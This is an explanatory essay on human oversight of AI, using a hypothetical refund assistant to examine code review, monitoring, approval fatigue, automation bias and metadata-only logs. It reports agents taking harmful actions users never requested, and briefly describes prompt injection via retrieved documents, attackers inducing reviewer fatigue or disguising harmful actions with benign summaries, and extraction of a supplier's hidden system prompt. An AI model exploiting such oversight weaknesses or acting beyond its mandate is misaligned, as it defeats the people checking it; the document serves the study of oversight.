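# Human oversight of AI in a commercial product: code review, behaviour monitoring and metadata-only audit logs

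## An AI pipeline in a product and the people who oversee it

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it might do. The term appears in laws, technical standards and what companies tell customers about their AI products. A company with a busy product can seldom pay someone to read every answer before it goes out, so it tends to cite three other practices as oversight. In code review, someone other than the author examines each proposed change to the product before its release. In behaviour monitoring, staff measure what the released product does so they can notice and correct failures. An audit log is a lasting record of who or what did what and when. Many companies design this log to hold only metadata (facts about an interaction, such as its time, the account and the model version) and to leave out the text of customers' messages,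 documents and the model's answers.

These practices make it easy to claim that the product has a "human in the loop". Whether that claim is justified depends on what each practice catches and on what the phrase means, which is less settled than its wide use suggests.

### One request through a refund assistant

A hypothetical online shop has a chat assistant that answers questions about orders and can pay refunds on its own. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. Six things happen before she receives it.

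1. **System prompt.** The shop's code begins with standing instructions that its engineers wrote in plain English: be polite, refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, never pay back more than the customer paid. The customer does not see them.
2. **Retrieval.** The code fetches her order from the shop's database and searches the refund policy for the passages on damaged goods. It joins all of this to the system prompt and her message in one long text.
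3. **Model call.** The code sends that text to a large language model, which another company may well host. Back comes a draft reply, along with a structured request to use the refund tool, giving an order number and an amount.
4. **Output filter.** A separate program checks the draft for things the shop never wants to send, such as abuse or another customer's address.
5. **Refund tool.** Ordinary code confirms that the order exists and that the amount does not exceed the price, then instructs the payment provider.
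6. **Reply.** The customer reads that her money is on its way.

The AI pipeline is everything between a customer's message and the reply or payment. The pipeline logic is the part that people can read and that determines what input the model receives, what it may do and what happens to its output. It includes the system prompt, the retrieval rules, the filter and the checks inside the refund tool, but not the model's numerical parameters. An engineer can read the refund tool's code to see why it rejects an amount that is too high, but can't read the model's parameters in the same way to see why it requested a particular refund.

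*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) follows a similar request through an insurer's assistant. A claims officer asks whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater), and the request passes through eight stages, the last of which is storage in histories, caches and logs. Two of the book's points also apply to the shop. First, the model receives the system prompt, customer message and retrieved documents as one sequence with nothing to tell them apart, so a sentence hidden in a retrieved document can work as an instruction. Second, an assistant with a tool is already an agent, a system that acts as well as answers. At the insurer, the model's text affects a claim only after the officer reads it and writes "not covered" on the file. The shop has no officer at that point, and the refund tool puts the model's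 output into effect instead.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a longer list of parts. It includes memory, planning and communication protocols, and counts controls, logging and monitoring among an agent's core components. It also separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, how far it can choose how to act. The refund assistant has a small action-space because it can only read orders and policy, write replies and pay refunds, but it does these things without asking anyone.

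The shop and its numbers are invented. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, about 35 a minute, and pays 2,000 refunds, one every 43 seconds on average. One per cent of the refunds are wrong, either because the shop's policy did not allow the payment or because the amount was incorrect. That makes 20 wrong refunds a day, or about 600 a month. This count excludes customers with valid claims whom the assistant turned away.

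### What counts as overseeing it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law who met at a seminar in 2025, gives the most detailed definition of human oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

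"Deliberate" does a good deal of work here. An engineer who happens to notice a strange refund while fixing something else has done the shop a favour, but oversight on this definition needs people whom the organisation has assigned to the job and trained for it. The work can also be spread over several people and departments. Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer (the assistant, its users and the rules around the task) from the oversight layer (the people watching it, with their tools and procedures), and they divide the oversight layer again into at least three:

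- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. At the shop it would be an employee who watches refunds as they come up and can stop one.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns over many cases, and its interventions change the system. An analyst at the shop notices over a fortnight that refunds for shoes have doubled, and has the system prompt rewritten.
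- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a compliance officer might use patient reports to order the retraining of a model; at the shop, the same role might fall to whoever answers for consumer law.

One person may hold two of these roles. Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework for high-risk uses and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where the stakes are much higher than in a kettle refund. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who review students' conversations with an AI, rests on the expectation, stated in its background section, that oversight of less critical tasks will become more common as systems grow more agentic.

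*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. Under this definition, monitoring system performance and making engineering decisions are not themselves oversight, though an oversight person may do both. The analyst with the shoe refunds would be overseeing the assistant under the wider definition but doing related work under this one.

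In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a different distinction, reserving "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid future ones. In these terms, a reviewer who blocks a faulty change is closer to exercising control, while an auditor reading last month's log is exercising oversight.

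The definition by Gaube and colleagues is the easiest for the shop to meet. All three practices can qualify if someone is responsible for them and can act on what they find. It is therefore the fairest definition for testing companies' claims, since it would be uninteresting to show that a claim fails only because the definition is narrow.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

One problem with the term "human in the loop" is that it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's interactions with a system provide data for further training. A person who labels training data is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense but may never see the system run.

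Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process. They call the human in the loop a gate and the human on the loop a switch.

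Suppose an employee at the shop has a screen of pending refunds. In one design, no refund goes out until she presses "approve". In another, each refund goes out after ten minutes unless she presses "cancel". The screens could look almost identical, but if she goes to lunch, the refunds pile up under the first design and all go out under the second. An older scale of automation levels places approval and veto only one step apart, at levels 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two.

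"Over the loop" can have two meanings. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) used it in its 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* as another name for "on the loop", where a human monitors the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. The term can also suggest someone further back, who sets the objectives and looks at overall results. The EU expert group's ethics guidelines include a similar role. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in a law firm's publication, the guidelines' third model is "human-in-command", which means high-level supervision and the power to decide when and how to use the system at all. The second meaning is more useful because "on the loop" already covers the first. At the shop, the person over the loop is the head of customer service, who decides that the assistant may pay refunds,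 sets the limits and reads the monthly totals.

These labels mean little until someone specifies which process the loop belongs to. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The same factory can be described as an automated line that a person oversees from outside, or as a single system with a human in the loop. Similarly, the shop's code reviewer is a human in the loop if the process is "release a new version of the assistant" and no version goes live without a reviewer's approval, but not if the process is "pay this customer's refund". For oversight of the product's outputs, the relevant process is the individual reply or refund, so "human in the loop" means that a person must act before that reply or refund takes effect.

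IMDA's framework describes a range of approval arrangements for agents. In the strictest, a human reviews and approves every action. In looser ones, the agent needs approval only at significant steps, such as any payment, or only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. In the loosest, the agent needs no approval while it works, though people may audit its actions afterwards. The refund assistant works under this last arrangement. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

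Grab, the ride-hailing company, reached a similar view about its own system. In a case the PDPC describes, Grab's AI had to make more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for staff to review one by one, and a poor allocation did little or no harm to life. Grab called its approach "human-out-of-the-loop", although it continuously reviewed the model's performance.

Baum and Laux hold that oversight proper is a form of on-the-loop work, since it means standing outside a process and being able to correct it. In their view, someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judgment oversees nothing. "In the loop" should therefore not be read as the highest grade of oversight. Checking every case also has drawbacks, even for people who mean to do it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 82 AI-graded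 test answers and 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small, with four groups of three, and the researchers chose the time limit, so the results show how such work can feel under pressure, not how well a properly staffed approval desk would do.

### Before, during and after

Faas and colleagues note that oversight can take place at design time, run time or inspection time. These stages roughly correspond to code review, behaviour monitoring and metadata-only audit logs, respectively.

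Code review comes before release. It resembles what Baum and Laux call anticipatory on-the-loop work, in which a person sets the limits within which the system will later act. They count this work as design unless the person can return to those limits and revise them in light of how the system behaves in operation. Review of the assistant's first version is therefore design, while review of the fortieth change, written because refunds for shoes had doubled, fits their description of on-the-loop work.

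Oversight is real-time only if somebody can still act before a particular output takes effect. Monitoring the assistant while it is in use is therefore not necessarily real-time oversight. If the payment provider moves the money within seconds and an analyst checks the refund rate the next morning, she can still change how later refunds are handled, but she can't stop the ones already paid. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight.

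Log review comes last and is also asynchronous; Baum and Laux give daily logs and weekly audits as examples. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* also worked after the fact, but they could read the conversations. An auditor with a metadata-only log cannot, and Manheim and Homewood caution that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened.

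The people in these positions also look at different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the details of a tool call. At the shop, the code reviewer sees the rule about damaged goods but not individual cases, such as a customer's kettle. The analyst sees the refund rate and perhaps a few sample conversations. The auditor can see that the assistant paid a particular refund at 14:06, but not why the customer asked for it.

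None of the three practices requires a person to approve individual outputs, so the assistant would still pay its 2,000 refunds on a day when the reviewer, the analyst and the auditor were all absent.

### The argument from three practices

Companies seldom spell out the reasoning that leads from these practices to the label. Spelled out for the refund assistant, it runs:

1. People review the pipeline's logic.
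2. People monitor the pipeline's behaviour.
3. Logs let people reconstruct what happened.
4. A system of which 1 to 3 hold is under human-in-the-loop oversight.

There is a reasonable argument for using the phrase this way. People examined the rules that govern every refund before those rules took effect. They can notice if refunds start to go wrong, and they can investigate when a customer or a regulator asks about a particular payment. A defender may fairly ask what an approval button would add to this, especially if a tired employee had to press it every 43 seconds. The defender can also point out that the phrase has been used loosely, for many kinds of human involvement.

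The argument can fail in two ways. First, its factual claims may be weaker than they sound, since reviewers may miss faults in the logic, monitoring may overlook 20 bad refunds among 2,000, and a log without content may not let anyone reconstruct much of what happened. Better review, monitoring and logging would fix this. Second, the conclusion may not follow even if the factual claims are true, because people can review, monitor and record a process without being a necessary step in it. Fixing this requires either a different label or a person who must approve refunds before they are paid.

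## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI system

Suppose the shop puts a human in the loop by hiring a reviewer who must approve every refund. This may not make wrong refunds any rarer. Researchers were studying people in her position long before large language models existed, and much of what they found is discouraging.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that a person must meet four conditions to do this effectively. She needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. She needs self-control, which means she can decide on any of the actions open to her and follow through. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she wants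 to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of customers and others. Each condition comes in degrees, and overseeing a system that handles kettle refunds requires less than overseeing one used in an insulin pump.

Sterz and colleagues also require causal power, epistemic access and self-control before they call someone morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacks any of these is therefore ineffective and, on their account, not to blame for the outcome.

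Oversight fails most obviously when the person has no working stop button. For example, the reviewer's "cancel" button might send a request to the payment provider, which has usually moved the money already. Her screen would look the same as if the button worked. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and they apply the term to workplaces where nobody acts on the person's decisions as well. A person can have causal power without a button, though. For an AI tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the person can disregard a recommendation and report the fault to the supplier.

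Lack of power may also affect how well people think they understand the situation. In an experiment in *Don't Blame Me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. These findings describe how participants felt, not how well they oversaw the drone.

A reviewer with a working button but only seconds for each refund can stop a refund but doesn't have time to find out whether she should. Sterz and colleagues accept that a split-second decision can be a real one, as when someone hits the stop button because a factory robot is about to injure a worker. That person can see the danger, but a wrong refund looks just like a right one until the reviewer opens the order, finds the delivery date and compares it with the policy. If that takes a minute and she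 has 20 seconds, she can only read the assistant's summary and decide whether it sounds plausible.

A reviewer who has plenty of time, can spot a wrong refund and has a working button to stop it may still hesitate if her manager judges her by how many refunds are waiting at five o'clock, because each block counts against her. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must correct unfairness in an AI's ranking of job applicants while also inviting only the strongest candidates. They add that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand because they can't think of a good explanation. A badly designed job can also lead some people to override correct outputs to feel needed. These problems are hard to see from outside because a reluctant approval leaves the same record as a careful one.

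A person overseeing an AI system needs self-control, and being sober and awake may not be enough. Sterz and colleagues argue that if overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however conscientious the person is.

### Watching a system that is usually right

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge used studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore monitor the display, which leaves open who notices when the alarms fail. One traditional remedy was to make operators write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they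 are.

A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. If the machine decides faster and weighs more factors, the person can't verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Checking also gets harder over time, because people lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983, plants relied on monitors who had once run the process by hand, and there was concern that later operators would never acquire those skills. The shop could face the same problem if its first reviewer spent five years handling refund claims herself and her successor has only ever approved the machine's decisions.

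The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to a refund desk, because the reviewer has a steady stream of cases to check. At 20 seconds each, she sees 90 refunds in half an hour, but only about one of them is wrong, by the shop's figures.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failures. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the person neglects the automated one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough, and it produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. The reviewer might overlook a second claim for the same kettle because the assistant did not mention the first. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the assistant writes "delivered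 within 30 days" and the reviewer approves the refund although her screen shows a delivery date 41 days ago.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Training reviewers to be careful is therefore a weak safeguard, although Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later.

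Improving the assistant can also make human review of it worse, because inattention can be reasonable. If the assistant is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer's attention usually does more good elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues note that a long run without bad consequences can turn this inattention into learned carelessness.

### People and AI against either one alone

People who check AI imperfectly may still do better with it than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as diagnosis and bird-spotting, the paper expressed each gap as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did 0.64 better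 than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the refund reviewer does.

The average results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same interface for several tasks, shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

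Most of that AI was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combinations fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular refund desk. Still, the pattern so far matches the earlier one, in an almost entirely different set of studies.

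The shop's assistant is already right about 99% of the refunds it pays. A reviewer who decided the same claims from the same information would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time to do better. She is more likely to help if she has information the assistant lacks, such as a photograph of the kettle or the customer's history of claims.

However, it may be too much to expect oversight to outperform both the person and the AI. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either would alone. The experiments mostly tested average performance, but a reviewer who wrongly blocks a few kettle refunds and stops a large fraudulent claim for televisions could lower the shop's average accuracy and still save it money.

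### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence about approval because they request it so often. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it used to request approval before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How We Built Claude Code Auto Mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving after enough clicks on "approve".

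Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto Mode Is Now the Default in Claude Code* (2026). At some point, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or told the product to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Users are much more likely to object when the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, and reject 39% of those plans.

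The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were presumably safe, as Anthropic concedes. A perfect reviewer at the refund desk would approve 99% of what she saw. An approval rate is little help in judging vigilance unless someone also knows how many of the requests were bad.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request would not have run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring. They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and allowed only six that testers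 refused.

Fatigue accounts for part of the failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even fresh testers let through about five in six, so rest breaks alone would not have solved the problem.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it would replace approval prompts with its own classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted file would not have affected them, so developers may guard their own code more closely. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the result but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may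 have differed in other ways.

People do better in some conditions. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants decided on an agent's actions as it worked, and each faced seven that overreached. They approved 96 of these 238 actions (about 40%) and stopped the rest. Because each person faced only seven such actions, the study can't show how they would have done after hundreds of requests in one afternoon.

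*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, which both build agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability: reviewers become less careful as they approve more requests. It also cites work from Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who deliberately induce fatigue or cause the reviewer to see a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A fraudster could try the second tactic at the shop by wording a message so that the assistant describes a doubtful claim as routine.

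### The refund desk in numbers

Approving 2,000 refunds a day at 20 seconds each takes 11.1 hours. That is nearly one and a half eight-hour shifts, even without breaks, questions to colleagues or claims that need a second look.

Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of wrong refunds, about the rate at which participants in the permission experiment stopped overreaching actions. She then stops 12 of the day's 20 wrong refunds and approves the other eight. Suppose she also wrongly blocks 2% of the 1,980 correct refunds. She then turns down about 40 customers who were entitled to their money, and more than three-quarters of the refunds she blocks are correct ones.

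The desk has raised the number of wrong outcomes from 20 a day to about 48. It may still save money, because a customer whose good refund is blocked can complain and get it the next day, while a wrong payment is probably gone. Leaving wages aside, the shop comes out ahead if blocking a good refund costs it less than about 30% of what paying a wrong one does. But the reviewer works about 56 minutes for each wrong refund she stops, which isn't worth the wages when the item is a kettle.

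The result depends heavily on her catch rate. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers, she would stop about three wrong refunds a day, or only one if she did no better than they did late in a session. Judging refunds is a different task from judging shell commands, so these figures only indicate how bad the result could be.

The reviewer also never sees customers whose valid claims the assistant rejected, because her screen lists only the refunds that the assistant proposes. Even if she made no mistakes, she would protect the shop from paying too much but do nothing for customers it pays too little.

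### The charge of false assurance

A human reviewer is expensive and misses things, and Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring one can itself do harm. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect of them. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-scoring algorithms, but typically for the worse, by detaining defendants whom the algorithm would have released.

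A requirement for human oversight reassures people even if the oversight doesn't work. Officials can adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected, on the grounds that somebody will catch its mistakes. Green argues that an algorithm which needs frequent correction should be improved or dropped, and that adding a person merely deflects criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warns that both the organisations that use such systems and the people affected by them may wrongly assume that human operators will detect every anomaly (EDPS, 2025).

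Blame then falls on whoever was closest to the mistake. When police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief also blamed the investigation and disciplined the detective, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green points out that the officers had not chosen the software.

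Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a system by absorbing the blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over it. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Elish also discusses the safety driver of an Uber test car, who faced possible criminal charges after the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

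The refund reviewer could easily end up in this position. Over a month she approves about 240 wrong refunds, each recorded under her name. If the losses come to light, the shop can truthfully say that a trained employee approved every payment, but it is less likely to mention that she had 20 seconds for each. According to Sterz and colleagues' account, she was not responsible for errors she had no means of recognising, but an approval record does not show whether she had the means.

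Green's objection is strongest for the decisions it was first made about, which concern prison, welfare and child protection. A refund is easier to reverse, and an ineffective reviewer at a shop does less harm. Green also mentions some contrary evidence, a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. Green does not want algorithms to run unsupervised, but would put the burden of proof on the organisation. It would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the particular system before it goes live, and keep checking afterwards. A government department would also have to publish a report and hold a vote or consultation. The shop could run a basic version of the experiment in a week by giving its reviewer a batch of old refunds whose correct outcomes it knows.

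### Giving the reviewer a job she can do

The usual reply to Green is that bad job design causes most of these failures. Three changes are often proposed, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

Selective escalation means sending only some cases to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th routine request, the second reviewer is approving out of habit and misses a malicious action that the first reviewer would have read carefully. Sending more actions for review can therefore be less safe. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has similarly argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people.

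Say the shop escalates 200 of its 2,000 refunds: the largest ones, repeat claimants, and cases where the order data and the customer's story disagree. Say too that these 200 include 14 of the 20 wrong refunds. The reviewer now has a full minute for each. Even if the extra time improves nothing, so that she still catches 60% of wrong refunds and blocks 2% of good ones, the day changes like this:

| | Time spent | Wrong refunds stopped | Wrong refunds paid | Good refunds blocked |
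|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | none | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All 2,000 refunds, 20 seconds each | 11.1 hours | 12 | 8 | about 40 |
| 200 escalated refunds, 60 seconds each | 3.3 hours | about 8 | about 12 | about 4 |

The shop catches about four fewer wrong refunds a day, but it blocks far fewer honest customers and spends less than a third of the time on review. These results depend on the invented figure of 14. If the escalation rule were no better than chance, the 200 escalated refunds would contain two wrong ones, and she would stop about one. The shop can find out how well the rule works only by also checking a random sample of the refunds it did not escalate.

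There is still little direct evidence for escalation. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their 2026 analysis found better joint performance where there was some division of labour, but they call this exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Sterz and colleagues describe a more precise technique, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. The machine goes ahead if the set contains only one answer; otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, limiting people's choice to the set made joint decisions more accurate.

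It also matters who writes the rule. In the permission experiment, a small group of participants wrote their own policies in advance for what the agent could do. In the initial sample, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action as it came up. A plausible rule can allow what it should have stopped, which is a reason to test the shop's rule on past refunds before relying on it.

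Claude Code's classifier is an extreme form of selective escalation. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more risky actions than people did, though it still missed 11%. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company that adopts this design may well be safer, but most of the protection comes from software, and the company can no longer say that a person approves each action.

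The second change is to add fake wrong refunds to the queue, with no real money attached, and count how many the reviewer blocks. Anthropic's experiment used this method and is the best available evidence that seeding errors can expose a check that isn't working, but it does not show that seeding makes reviewers more alert. Bainbridge considered a related idea, artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, and called it a mistake because they would stop trusting the machine. Fake cases avoid some of this loss of trust if the shop tells its staff about the practice and reveals each fake straight after the decision.

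Measuring how often a reviewer catches fakes takes a large sample. If she catches 12 of 20 in one day, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. After a month and 600 fakes, the shop would know it to within about four points, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to invent.

The third change is protected time: enough minutes per case, limits on how long anyone reviews without a break, and no penalty if the queue grows because a reviewer stopped to look. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports shorter stints. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants who had disliked checking every answer were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases, and they wanted their role clearly explained. The higher rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is also suggestive, although people may reject a plan because they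 prefer a different one, not because it is dangerous.

How the reviewer spends her time may matter as much as how much time she has. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, though Sterz and colleagues note that people find systems that require this less acceptable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At the shop, the reviewer could decide a few claims a day from only the order and the customer's message, which would keep her in practice and give the shop an independent judgment to compare with the assistant's. None of these studies compared the number of errors caught by groups of reviewers given different amounts of time. The shop could make that comparison in two weeks, using its seeded refunds.

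## Reviewing the logic of an AI pipeline

An employee who approves every refund has 2,000 cases a day to review. The engineer who reviews changes to the refund assistant might see five a week, though AI coding tools are increasing that number, and no change goes live until she approves it. She has the time and the veto that the refund reviewer lacked. But she is reviewing the assistant's instructions, and it is hard to predict its decisions from them.

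### What the reviewer can read

She can read most of the rules that govern the assistant, including the system prompt and the retrieval rules, which determine the policy documents the code searches and the number of passages it fetches. She can also see the refund tool's permissions (it can pay money back to the original card but not to a new one) and its spending limit. Suppose the limit is £100 a refund, and the code passes larger claims to the shop's staff. Routing rules send questions about delivery to a small, cheap model and refund claims to a larger one. A threshold sets how suspicious a draft must look before the output filter blocks it. Fallbacks determine what happens when something breaks, and logging calls determine which facts about each conversation the shop keeps.

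Reading the pipeline's code carefully catches faults. For example, a fallback might fill in today's date whenever the order database fails to supply a delivery date, which would make old orders with missing dates look new to the model. A reviewer can spot this by reading the line, without running the code.

A reviewer can't tell how the model will respond by reading the prompt. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a prompt's content, which is its text, from its behaviour, which is a description of the output it leads to. The reviewer sees only the content, and not all of it, because a prompt in a product is a template. The code fills it in with each customer's message, order and policy passages, so the model never receives the exact text the reviewer approved.

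Liang and colleagues interviewed 16 developers, watched eight at work and surveyed 50, and then listed 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt. They checked 72 tools and found that none supported 16 of these needs, including four of the most important. They hope that future tools will help, but accept that tools may never fully meet several of the needs, because models are opaque and can give different outputs for the same input.

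The model's supplier may also add text that the shop's reviewer never sees. *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"* describes a test in which Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the interface that other companies' products use. The model gave the correct date, although the request didn't contain it. It did so again, in French, when Willison supplied a system prompt telling it to speak French. OpenAI had evidently added its own instructions. Another user extracted what looked like the rest of them, including a default setting for how wordy answers should be. Willison thought that text was probably genuine but couldn't confirm it.

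### Two small changes, from proposal to rollback

Suppose two engineers at the shop propose changes. One change raises the refund limit from £100 to £200, because staff are spending too long on claims for coffee machines. The other adds the line "Do not ask for information you do not need" to the system prompt, because customers have complained about being questioned.

Each proposal shows the old text beside the new and gives the reason for the change. The shop's release system assigns each proposal to a named reviewer who did not write it. For the refund limit, she checks that the new number appears everywhere the old one did and that the head of customer service agreed to it. For the prompt, she checks that the new line doesn't contradict the others. She finds no problem with either change.

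Automated tests then run the refund tool on fixed inputs and confirm that it accepts £200, rejects £200.01 and still rejects any amount above what the customer paid. The same input gives the same result every time, so these tests are good evidence that the tool enforces the limit. They also pass after the prompt edit, but that is almost no evidence about the edit, which didn't change the code they test.

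| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Can the assistant now pay £150 without a person? | Reading the refund tool: yes |
| Can it pay £250? | Reading the refund tool, and checking that no other code can reach the payment provider: no |
| Does the new prompt line contradict the 30-day rule? | Reading the prompt: no |
| Will the assistant stop asking whether the kettle was broken on arrival or broke in use? | An evaluation |
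| Will it pay more claims that it should refuse? | An evaluation |
| Will more people make false claims of £150 once they learn that nobody checks them? | Neither; the shop has to watch what happens |

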